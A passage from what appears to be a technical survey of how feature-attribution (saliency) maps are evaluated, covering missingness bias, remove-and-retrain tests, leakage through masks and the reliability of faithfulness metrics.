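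*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further, stating that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias. That claim is too strong, because ordinary transformers aren't trained on incomplete images, and the remaining position codes still show which parts are missing. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found that built-in support for missing inputs could even increase the bias of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on two medical datasets. More conventional fills gave inconsistent results across their images, texts and tables.

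Token dropping does have some independent support. Blücher and colleagues found that dropping tokens and diffusion inpainting had similar effects on a transformer's predictions and hidden activity, although one deletes the region and the other fills it with generated content. But token dropping is also coarse. A 224 by 224 pixel image has only 196 tokens, and when a region didn't line up with the patches, Jain and colleagues dropped every token it touched.

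### A test that needs no fill

Hsieh and colleagues avoid replacement altogether by asking how little a set of features has to change before the prediction changes. For a set S, they define:

ε(S) = min ‖δ‖, such that x + δ gets a different predicted class and δ is zero outside S

If S contains the features that matter most, a small change to them should be enough to change the prediction, so a low ε(S) is good. If only the remaining features may change, a high value is good. Hsieh and colleagues compute both values for the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45% of the features, and summarise each set of values with the area under its curve. Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for a large network, so they estimate it with a standard adversarial attack. The estimate is an upper limit on ε(S), so a weak attack would make the perturbed features look less important than they are.

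Suppose the class in the example changes when 3x₁ + x₂ falls below 2. The score of 2.5 has to fall by 0.5, so x₁ alone must fall by about 0.17 or x₂ alone by 0.5, and the test ranks x₁ first. The calculation needs no fill value, and it uses the features' current values only to set the distance to the threshold. For a linear model, the best ranking under this test is therefore by rates, the sizes of the weights, which the gradient gives, rather than by contributions. If a threshold defined the classes in the investment example, the $1,000 investment would come first.

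Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gradient may have done well in their experiments because it doesn't assume a fill for removed pixels. On ImageNet photographs, with only the top-ranked pixels allowed to change, it scored 45.5, where lower is better. Random order scored 56.1, occlusion 58.5 and SHAP 60.0. Hsieh and colleagues' own method, which searches for the pixels that optimise the criterion, scored 44.0, but this wasn't a statistically significant improvement on the gradient.

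They also tested their method with ordinary deletion on the handwritten digits. It came first or second with every fill except black, where it came sixth of eight methods. So a map that does well on the fill-free test can still do poorly with a common fill.

The test requires choosing a distance measure instead of a fill. Hsieh and colleagues use the L2 norm, which treats a change of 0.1 as equally large in every pixel. This is reasonable for images, but in a table of data, recording a person's height in centimetres instead of metres would make the same change in height count as 100 times larger. The smallest change that alters a prediction may also be an adversarial pattern that never occurs in real photographs, so avoiding an artificial fill doesn't guarantee a realistic image.

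## Retraining or adapting the model to images with missing pixels

Researchers can retrain or adapt the model to handle images with missing pixels instead of looking for a better fill. Otherwise, the score may fall either because the removed pixels contained evidence or because the altered image is unlike those the model was trained on.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new ResNet-50s trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the evidence needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

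### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built this retraining step into a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in every image with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on each altered training set.
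4. Measure its accuracy on the matching altered test set. Lower accuracy is better, because it means that the map found pixels the new network couldn't do without.
5. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The experiments used ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). Testing 18 ways of ranking pixels, first by removing the top pixels and then by keeping them instead, required 540 altered datasets and about 2,700 trained networks. Two of the rankings, random order and an edge-detecting filter, were controls that ignore the model.

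The table shows percentage accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels. SmoothGrad-squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random order | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
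| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 64.93 | 69.19 | 47.71 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad-squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| Gradient with VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The three basic methods did worse than random order on every dataset. Guided backpropagation was slightly ahead of random order at 10% removal, although Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods did worse at every removal level. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help much. When applied to the gradient on Food-101, it left accuracy at 83.14%, only 1.4 points below the accuracy on intact images. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad did far better than all the other methods.

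The signs of the values in the basic maps explain part of this. Pixels with negative values rank last, so the pixels left after 90% removal are those with the most strongly negative values, which may matter to the network as much as the positive ones. Squaring a single map removes the signs, and this made the basic methods slightly better than random order. SmoothGrad-squared still did far better, and Hooker and colleagues don't explain the rest of the gain.

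The two winning methods do less well in the reverse test. On ImageNet, networks trained on only the top 10% of pixels reached 63.25% accuracy with SmoothGrad-squared and 53.38% with VarGrad, both applied to the gradient, compared with 63.60% for a random 10%. On Birdsnap, however, both methods also beat random order in this test.

### What retraining changes

ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one that produced the maps. In the earlier example, two sensors always agree, the model is f = x₁, and its correct map is (1, 0). If the evaluator removes x₁ and retrains, the new model will use x₂ and lose no accuracy. The correct map therefore gets the same poor result as the incorrect map (0, 1).

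Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can make a good ranking score poorly, and they test several removal levels partly to catch the sudden drop in accuracy when the last redundant copy is removed. They also argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the original model may have ignored a useful feature that the retrained model would have used.

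Hooker and colleagues' own test on artificial data shows that the two questions can have different answers. Each example had 16 features. All of them contained noise from a shared source, but only four carried the signal that determined the label. The researchers removed the other 12 first, which was the worst possible ranking by their standard. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it didn't fall until those 12 features (75%) were gone. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining gives the right answer. But a linear model can use the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so the original model probably did depend on them. Retraining correctly showed that the label could be predicted without them, but it didn't test whether the original model used them.

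*GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction, describing ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method identifies the key features of a dataset. ROAR also needs maps for the whole training set and gives one accuracy for the attribution method, so it can't score a single map.

### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. Their example is a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the evaluator blanks it out. The retrained network can then classify the image by which side is blank, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly despite being correct.

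They analyse the problem with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that A and B tell about each other. More information about the class generally allows higher accuracy, so it can stand in for the accuracy of a retrained network. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. The information that x′ and M together give about C can be added up in either order, and setting the two sums equal gives:

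I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that the retrained network can learn. The first term on the right is the information the altered image adds when the mask is already known, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The third is the information the mask would still add when the altered image is already known, and it cancels some or all of the second.

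In the left-or-right example, the class is worth one bit. If the mask covers exactly the object and the background is uninformative, the terms are as follows:

| Fill | Altered image, given the mask | Mask alone | Mask, given the altered image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colour found nowhere else | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfectly realistic background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Filling the removed pixels with a recognisable colour makes the mask visible in the image, so nothing offsets the information the mask leaks. If the fill is perfect, the network cannot detect which pixels were removed.

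In practice, the masks leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the black-and-white masks. With masks from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. A second small network could tell almost without error which pixels had been filled with the average colour.

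### Filling the gaps from their neighbours

Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, fills in missing pixels in a way that is harder to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on each other and have to be solved together. Adding a little random noise then hides the exact pattern.

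Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and measured how well different versions of the test agreed on their ranking (1 is perfect agreement):

| Versions compared | Average-colour fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
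| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, retraining hardly changed the ranking, so RemOve And Debias (ROAD) omits it. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate integrated gradients, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. It also tests the original network instead of a retrained one, which removes the main objection to ROAR.

The new fill changed how the methods ranked. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad version ranked last under MoRF and first under LeRF when the fill was the average colour. With the noisy linear fill, it ranked first under both, and the SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad versions ranked last.

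The agreement figures are good evidence that average-colour fill was distorting the results, but weaker evidence that ROAD ranks methods correctly, because two versions of a test with the same masks and fill can share the same bias. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, so most gaps are small. Rong and colleagues report that larger Food-101 photographs supported their findings, but averaging neighbours across a wide gap produces a smooth smear that doesn't look like part of a real photograph.

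### Why smoother maps score better

One shared bias concerns the shape of the masks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported an early sign of it. The paper introduced an attribution method called InputIBA and tested it with ROAR on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM did slightly better than InputIBA, and the researchers suspected this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth. When they blurred the InputIBA maps, the difference largely disappeared.

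Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, turned this into a systematic objection. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't increase the information it carries about its source. Blurring a saliency map without using the model therefore can't add information about the model, yet the blurred map may still get a better ROAR score.

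Retraining can give a better score to a map that contains no information about the model, as a two-pixel example shows. Each pixel is an independent fair coin flip, and the label equals the first pixel. Suppose a badly trained model relies on the second pixel and the map correctly highlights it. The evaluator removes the second pixel, and a retrained network predicts the label perfectly from the first. Now suppose the map always highlights the first pixel, whatever the model does. The evaluator removes that pixel, and the retrained network can only guess. The constant map gets the better score because removing the pixel it highlights lowers the retrained network's accuracy more.

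For real images, they applied a Gaussian blur or max-pooling to the maps. Max-pooling replaces each value with the largest in its neighbourhood. They tested three datasets, nine kinds of map and removal levels of 10%, 30% and 50%, for a total of 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of them and max-pooling in 74. Under ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. Results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse.

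These counts don't prove that the improvements were spurious. Blurring a noisy photograph adds no information either, but it can make the subject easier to see, and a blurred saliency map could likewise be a better ranking than a speckled one. A comparison of two random controls on photographs of birds is more convincing, because neither control contains anything about the model. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks in per cent:

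| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a missing rectangle can hide a whole object, such as a bird. A randomly placed rectangle would therefore outscore many attribution methods in a test whose only control is scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues used that control, and they noticed that SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects. Some of the two methods' large lead may therefore come from the shape of their masks.

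Song and colleagues also measured each map's total variation, which is low when neighbouring values are similar. Total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and removal level. They recommend reporting it alongside the ROAR score. Comparing each map with equally smooth random maps would be a more direct control.

### Moving the image instead of removing pixels

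Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing whole pixels. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second, and either pixel is enough to tell them apart. The saliency maps (1, 2) and (2, 1) get the same ROAR result, because accuracy falls only when both pixels are removed. They also object that the result depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

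GOAR subtracts the attribution map from the image in increasingly strong steps. Subtraction alone would leave traces of the map that a retrained network could learn, so a diffusion model adds a little noise and then cleans the image up. The researchers retrain a network on the resulting images and, at each strength, count the images it has misclassified at that strength or any lower one. Without the cleaning step, every attribution method did worse than random.

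On tabular data where an interpretable model provided reference answers, GOAR's results usually matched them far better than ROAR's did. For census records, the correlation with one measure of agreement was 0.97 for GOAR and −0.75 for ROAR. However, a linear model's output changes fastest along its gradient, so a test that moves the input along the map suits maps that show rates of change. The gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best on real data. Park and colleagues themselves accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels, which is what most users of a saliency map want.

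### Training once on random masks

Random training masks can't reveal the class, and one network trained with them can be used to score every attribution method. An early example is EVAL-X, introduced by Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), which is a separate evaluator trained to predict the label from any subset of the features.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, prefer to change the model that people will actually use. They first question the usual account of the problem. They argue that, for one fixed model, the score clearly fell because some features were replaced. A model trained on inputs with replaced features would be a different model.

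Their own objection is that the result depends partly on arbitrary details of the model's setup. Suppose a language model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and the evaluator removes a word by replacing it with a special mask token. That token never appeared during this training, so the model's output depends on its random starting weights and other settings, not on anything it learned from the data. People who read an importance score don't expect it to measure the effects of those settings.

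Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each text to the training data, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the explanation scores. On SNLI's sentence pairs, the Anchors method scored better than LIME on sufficiency before the change (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better) and worse afterwards (31.0 against 27.1).

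### Removing less at a time

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) also limit how much the evaluator removes. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with a random share of the features removed, up to a cap. In the test, they remove a random part of the top-ranked features, up to the same cap. For example, removing half of the top 400 pixels in a 1,000-pixel image would mean removing 200, but with a 10% cap they would remove only 100.

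To check the metric, they mixed more and more noise into a map they assumed to be good. A sound metric should rank the versions from least to most noisy. In the table, 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact reverse (the paper prints the opposite signs). "Fidelity" removes all the top features and "R-Fidelity" removes a random part of them, both without retraining.

| Images and map | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
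|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every row, but R-Fidelity matched it in three of the four without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement seems to come from removing fewer features. ROAR almost exactly reversed the order for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. A preference for smooth masks can't explain this, since noise makes a map less smooth. Zheng and colleagues blame leakage through the masks and possible problems in retraining.

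The test is fairly easy. A metric that scores noisier maps lower may still fail to rank two different attribution methods correctly. When the evaluator kept the top features instead of removing them, all four metrics produced the correct overall order in all four cases.

### Deleting one patch

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match training to testing more closely than the other methods do. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the network with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. In the test, they delete each patch in turn and record how much the logit drops. The in-domain single deletion score is the rank correlation between these 16 drops and the sums of the map's values over the same patches. The fine-tuning data therefore contains intact images and images with one missing patch in the same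 proportions as the test.

Fine-tuning took about seven hours for a ResNet-50 and raised its accuracy on intact images slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. The table compares scores on the original and fine-tuned networks:

| Method | Original ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, random-noise reference | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.208 | 0.196 |
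| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad-squared | 0.168 | 0.075 |

After fine-tuning, integrated gradients with a random-noise reference ranked above Grad-CAM, though the full rankings with and without fine-tuning still had a correlation of 0.89. The choice of fill had little effect, as rankings with zero fill had a correlation of 0.99 with those for random fill and 0.96 with those for blur. SmoothGrad-squared, one of the two clear winners under ROAR, lowered the score of integrated gradients in this test.

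Deleting one patch at a time gives this stability, but it can't show how patches act in combination. The 16 falls in score are themselves an occlusion map, so occlusion with the same patches and fill would get a perfect 1 by definition. BagNet-33, a network designed to add up evidence from small parts of the image, scored 0.797 with its built-in maps. This is expected if its patches contribute almost independently, and it doesn't mean that its maps would do equally well in a test of combinations.

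### Which model each procedure tests

| Procedure | Model that the map explains | Model whose output is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion, ROAD | Original | Original |
| ROAR, GOAR | Original | New networks trained on data altered according to the maps |
| EVAL-X | Original | Separate evaluator trained on random masks |
| F-Fidelity | Original | Fine-tuned copy of the original |
| In-domain single deletion score | Fine-tuned network | The same fine-tuned network |
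| Training by Hase and colleagues | Model trained on random masks | The same model |

Even light fine-tuning can change which map is correct. If the model f = x₁ is fine-tuned on examples in which either sensor may be missing, training may push it to use x₂ as well. F-Fidelity could then penalise the map (1, 0), even though it is correct for the original model. Hesse and colleagues avoid this mismatch by computing the maps on the fine-tuned network.

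Hesse and colleagues also checked how much fine-tuning had changed their networks. On average, the probability assigned to the correct class differed by 0.049 between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. This suggests that fine-tuning changed the model little on ordinary images. But when they deleted the patch whose removal hurt accuracy most, the original classified 41.9% of images correctly and the fine-tuned version 54.0%. Fine-tuning changed the response to missing patches most, and the test measures that response.

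The mismatch disappears if people use the adapted model, as Hase and colleagues recommend. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes the same approach with RoBERTa, a language model that already has a mask token, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. Someone who has to explain a model already in use can't do this without replacing it. They can test the original, which leaves the uncertainty about the fill, or test an adapted copy and show separately that the two models rely on the same features.

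## Whether the metrics agree with one another

Two metrics can give opposite results for the same maps. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) compared three attribution methods on handwritten digits pasted onto small photographs, using two common measures of faithfulness, pixel flipping and faithfulness correlation. One measure ranked the gradient first and the other ranked it last.

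A metric is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Without correct saliency maps to compare against, researchers can't check validity directly, but they can check reliability, which a metric needs in order to be valid. A reliable metric can still be invalid, just as a bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too many is consistent but wrong.

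Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took their reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, which also measures things that nobody can observe directly. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, with 86% accuracy, and used all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods: the gradient, gradient times input, a form of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive values. They added an edge detector as a control because its maps look like saliency maps but don't depend on the network.

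They scored the maps with AOPC, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in either MoRF or LeRF order. They also used Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's correlation, which replaces one pixel at a time. They ran every test both with the dataset's average colour as the replacement and with random colours.

### Agreement between images

One of their tests asks whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They measure this with Krippendorff's alpha:

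α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the rankings are all the same, about 0 if they are random, and negative if they disagree systematically.

Suppose there are only two methods and many images, and one method wins on a share p of the images. Two randomly chosen images have different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), compared with 1/2 by chance, so alpha is 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. To reach 0.65, one method must win on about 90% of the images. If it wins on 60%, alpha is only 0.04.

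Tomsett and colleagues found no value above 0.48:

| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
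| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Even 0.48 overstates how consistent the rankings are, because the edge detector ranked near the bottom on most images. Among the real attribution methods, the highest value was 0.37.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) reuse this test in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. They explain that if a ranking holds on nearly all the test images, it will very likely hold on new ones, so a user can choose one method and keep using it. If alpha is low, the method with the best average score may not produce the best map for the next image.

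But an average can be reliable even when alpha is low. If one method wins on 60% of 10,000 images, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so that method almost certainly wins more often. Tomsett and colleagues also found very narrow confidence intervals for their average scores, although the scores of individual images varied widely.

The test also assumes that the correct ranking of methods is the same for every image, which may be false. If one method described the network best on a frog and another on a truck, even a perfect metric would have a low alpha. The scores did depend on the class. Frogs, for example, had better MoRF scores than other classes but worse LeRF scores. The low alpha values therefore combine errors in the metrics with real differences between images, and alpha can't separate them.

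### Opposite rankings from opposite orders

The rankings also depended on whether the most relevant pixels (MoRF) or the least relevant pixels (LeRF) were replaced first. Under MoRF, gradient times input did best with the average-colour fill, and SHAP did best with random colours. Under LeRF, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best with both fills, SHAP came third and gradient times input came last.

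Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations. First, edge-like maps give low values to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over these areas removes little that the network needs. Second, the average-colour fill doesn't completely erase an edge, because giving every pixel along it the same new colour leaves it visible with a different contrast. This hurts the MoRF scores of edge-like maps, which did improve with random colours.

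They also explain the reversal by the negative values that SHAP and gradient times input give to pixels that count against the class. LeRF removes these pixels first, which in theory should raise the model's score. But the network classified 59% of the images with more than 99% confidence, so the score had almost no room to rise and could only fall as the image deteriorated. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, both methods beat random order under LeRF. Some of the reversal therefore comes from confident predictions and the treatment of negative values, and is weak evidence of which maps are faithful.

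### Correlations between metrics

If two metrics measure the same quality, images whose maps do well on one should also do well on the other. Tomsett and colleagues calculated rank correlations across the images, separately for each method:

| Metrics compared | Gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
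| Single-pixel correlation and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with the two fills | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

They conclude that the metrics generally don't measure the same thing. MoRF and LeRF conflict more than it seems, because of the signs of the correlations. A good map has a high AOPC under MoRF and a low one under LeRF, so agreement would produce a negative correlation. Unless the researchers reversed one of the scores first, which they don't mention, the correlation of 0.77 for SHAP means that maps that looked best under MoRF tended to look worst under LeRF. By the same reasoning, the small negative correlations in the second row indicate weak agreement.

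A likely cause is that, for some images, the network's confidence drops whichever pixels are removed, so AOPC is high in both most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first order. ABPC and symmetric relevance gain remove much of this effect by subtracting one curve from the other.

Fragility also complicates another of their tests, which checks whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image. For MoRF, the average correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67, excluding the edge detector. Tomsett and colleagues count a high value as a sign of reliability, but a metric that depended only on the image, and not on the map, would get a perfect result. Fresz and colleagues give the test the more suitable purpose of checking whether a metric can consistently identify difficult images.

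Tomsett and colleagues tested one model on one dataset, so they claim only that such metrics can be unreliable. They recommend that people repeat the tests on their own models and data.

### Disturbing the image and the network

Hedström and colleagues built a more general test, MetaQuantus, which checks how a metric's scores respond to two sizes of disturbance. A slight disturbance leaves the predicted class unchanged, and the scores should stay about the same. A disruptive one changes the predicted class, and the scores should get worse. It works as follows:

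1. Score the maps of several attribution methods on a set of images.
2. Disturb either the images, by adding noise, or the network, by multiplying its weights by random numbers. In their example settings, the slight image noise is at most 0.001 and the disruptive noise ranges from 0 to 1.
3. Compute new maps and score them, and repeat this several times.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the scores have shifted.
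5. After slight disturbances, count how often a method keeps its rank on an image. After disruptive ones, count how often its score gets worse.

Steps 4 and 5 give four numbers between 0 and 1, two for each size of disturbance, and the final score is their average. The main comparison used ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-18 classifier and three attribution methods. In each pair of numbers in the table, one comes from disturbing the images and the other from disturbing the network, in no particular order.

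| Metric | Ranks kept after slight disturbance | Scores worse after disruption | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.71 and 0.72 | 0.57 and 0.86 | 0.698 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 and 0.33 | 0.47 and 0.55 | 0.480 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.94 and 0.92 | 0.45 and 0.02 | 0.610 |

Max-sensitivity ranked the three methods very consistently. Faithfulness correlation did no better than chance, which would keep a given method in the same place a third of the time. Pixel flipping was in between. With six methods on plain handwritten digits, only about 30% of its ranks stayed the same, compared with 80% for max-sensitivity and 17% by chance.

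Randomness in the metrics, rather than the slight noise, may have changed these rankings. Both faithfulness metrics filled the removed pixels with random values, and faithfulness correlation also chose the pixels at random, so scoring the same maps twice would change some of the ranks even without the noise. If this randomness is the cause, averaging over more random fills would make the metrics more consistent but require more runs of the model.

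The 0.02 for max-sensitivity means that only 2% of its scores in that test got worse after the disruption. The scores shifted significantly, so most must have improved. Hedström and colleagues count this against the metric, though they acknowledge in an appendix that scores won't always get worse in practice. A lower max-sensitivity would be correct if the damaged network's gradient hardly varied, because its gradient maps would then hardly change, however poorly it classified.

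The final score is also easy to misread. The researchers tested a fake metric that always returns the same numbers. It passes both parts of the slight-disturbance test and fails both parts of the disruption test, so its final score is 0.5. On ImageNet, faithfulness correlation scored lower than this, and max-sensitivity scored only 0.11 higher. A good metric with some randomness can't reach 1, because one of the four numbers in the score is a p-value. When nothing has shifted, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Even with perfect scores on the other three numbers, the metric's final score would average about 0.88.

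Hedström and colleagues also report that metrics of the same kind, such as two faithfulness metrics, tend to have similar MetaQuantus results, and they contrast this with the weak correlations found by Tomsett and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because two metrics can be equally sensitive to noise and still rank the attribution methods in opposite orders. Hedström and colleagues themselves stress that a reliable metric isn't necessarily a valid one.

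### Settings that change the winner

Conflicts also arise within a single metric, because each one has settings that the evaluator must choose. Wickstrøm and colleagues give a simple example with pixel flipping on handwritten digits, where lower scores are better and only the fill changes:

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

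The gradient ranks first when the perturbed pixels are filled with noise, and LRP ranks first when they are blurred. Both fills are common in the literature, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that someone had chosen one to get a particular result.

Their search could make any of the three methods rank first on chest X-rays, but on ImageNet the gradient ranked first in every comparison they print, and they conclude that the ImageNet rankings are harder to manipulate. Their average ranks cast doubt on this. Across all 18 combinations of settings, the gradient had the worst average rank on ImageNet, 0.41, compared with 0.26 for LRP and 0.33 for KernelSHAP, so it must have lost under many settings that the search didn't select.

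The search formula may explain this. It subtracts both rivals' scores from the favoured method's score, and the search picks the setting with the lowest total. That total depends on the general level of the scores as well as the order of the methods. For example, suppose lower scores are better. If the favoured method scores 10 and its rivals 11 and 12, the total is −13. If it scores 20 and both rivals score 19, the total is −18, so the search would choose the second setting even though the favoured method comes last. Someone who searched for the largest winning margin instead could probably manipulate the ImageNet comparison more.

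Wickstrøm and colleagues' remedy is to average each method's rank over all the settings, but these averages differ little between methods. With three methods the scale runs from 0 to 0.67, and random ranking would give each method an average of 0.33. LRP and KernelSHAP average 0.29 and 0.31 overall, both close to that. The ranks are also relative, so adding or removing one method can change the others' results. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set of settings could even make manipulation easier.

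Averaging ranks across settings makes most sense if all the settings are imperfect measures of the same property. If zero fill and blur measure different properties, the average rank doesn't measure either one.

### Metrics that test different claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that metrics usually conflict, mainly because they test different claims about the model. Their clearest evidence is a four-feature model in which removing each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. They compare three saliency maps of this model, using each map's top two features to compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

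| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map scores best on each metric. This example involves no random fills, sampling or noise, so repeating the calculation gives the same numbers. Perfectly reliable metrics can therefore disagree, and improving their reliability won't resolve every conflict.

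To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues write each metric in a common form, which they call a faithfulness functional:

Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], for comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original. The rule ℓ assesses the model's response to each one, and A aggregates the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight metrics in this form, including these five:

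| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Squared error of the predicted fall in score | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the map's values | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Fall in score | Mean |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features removed in growing numbers | Fall in score | Mean |
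| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | Score that remains | Mean |

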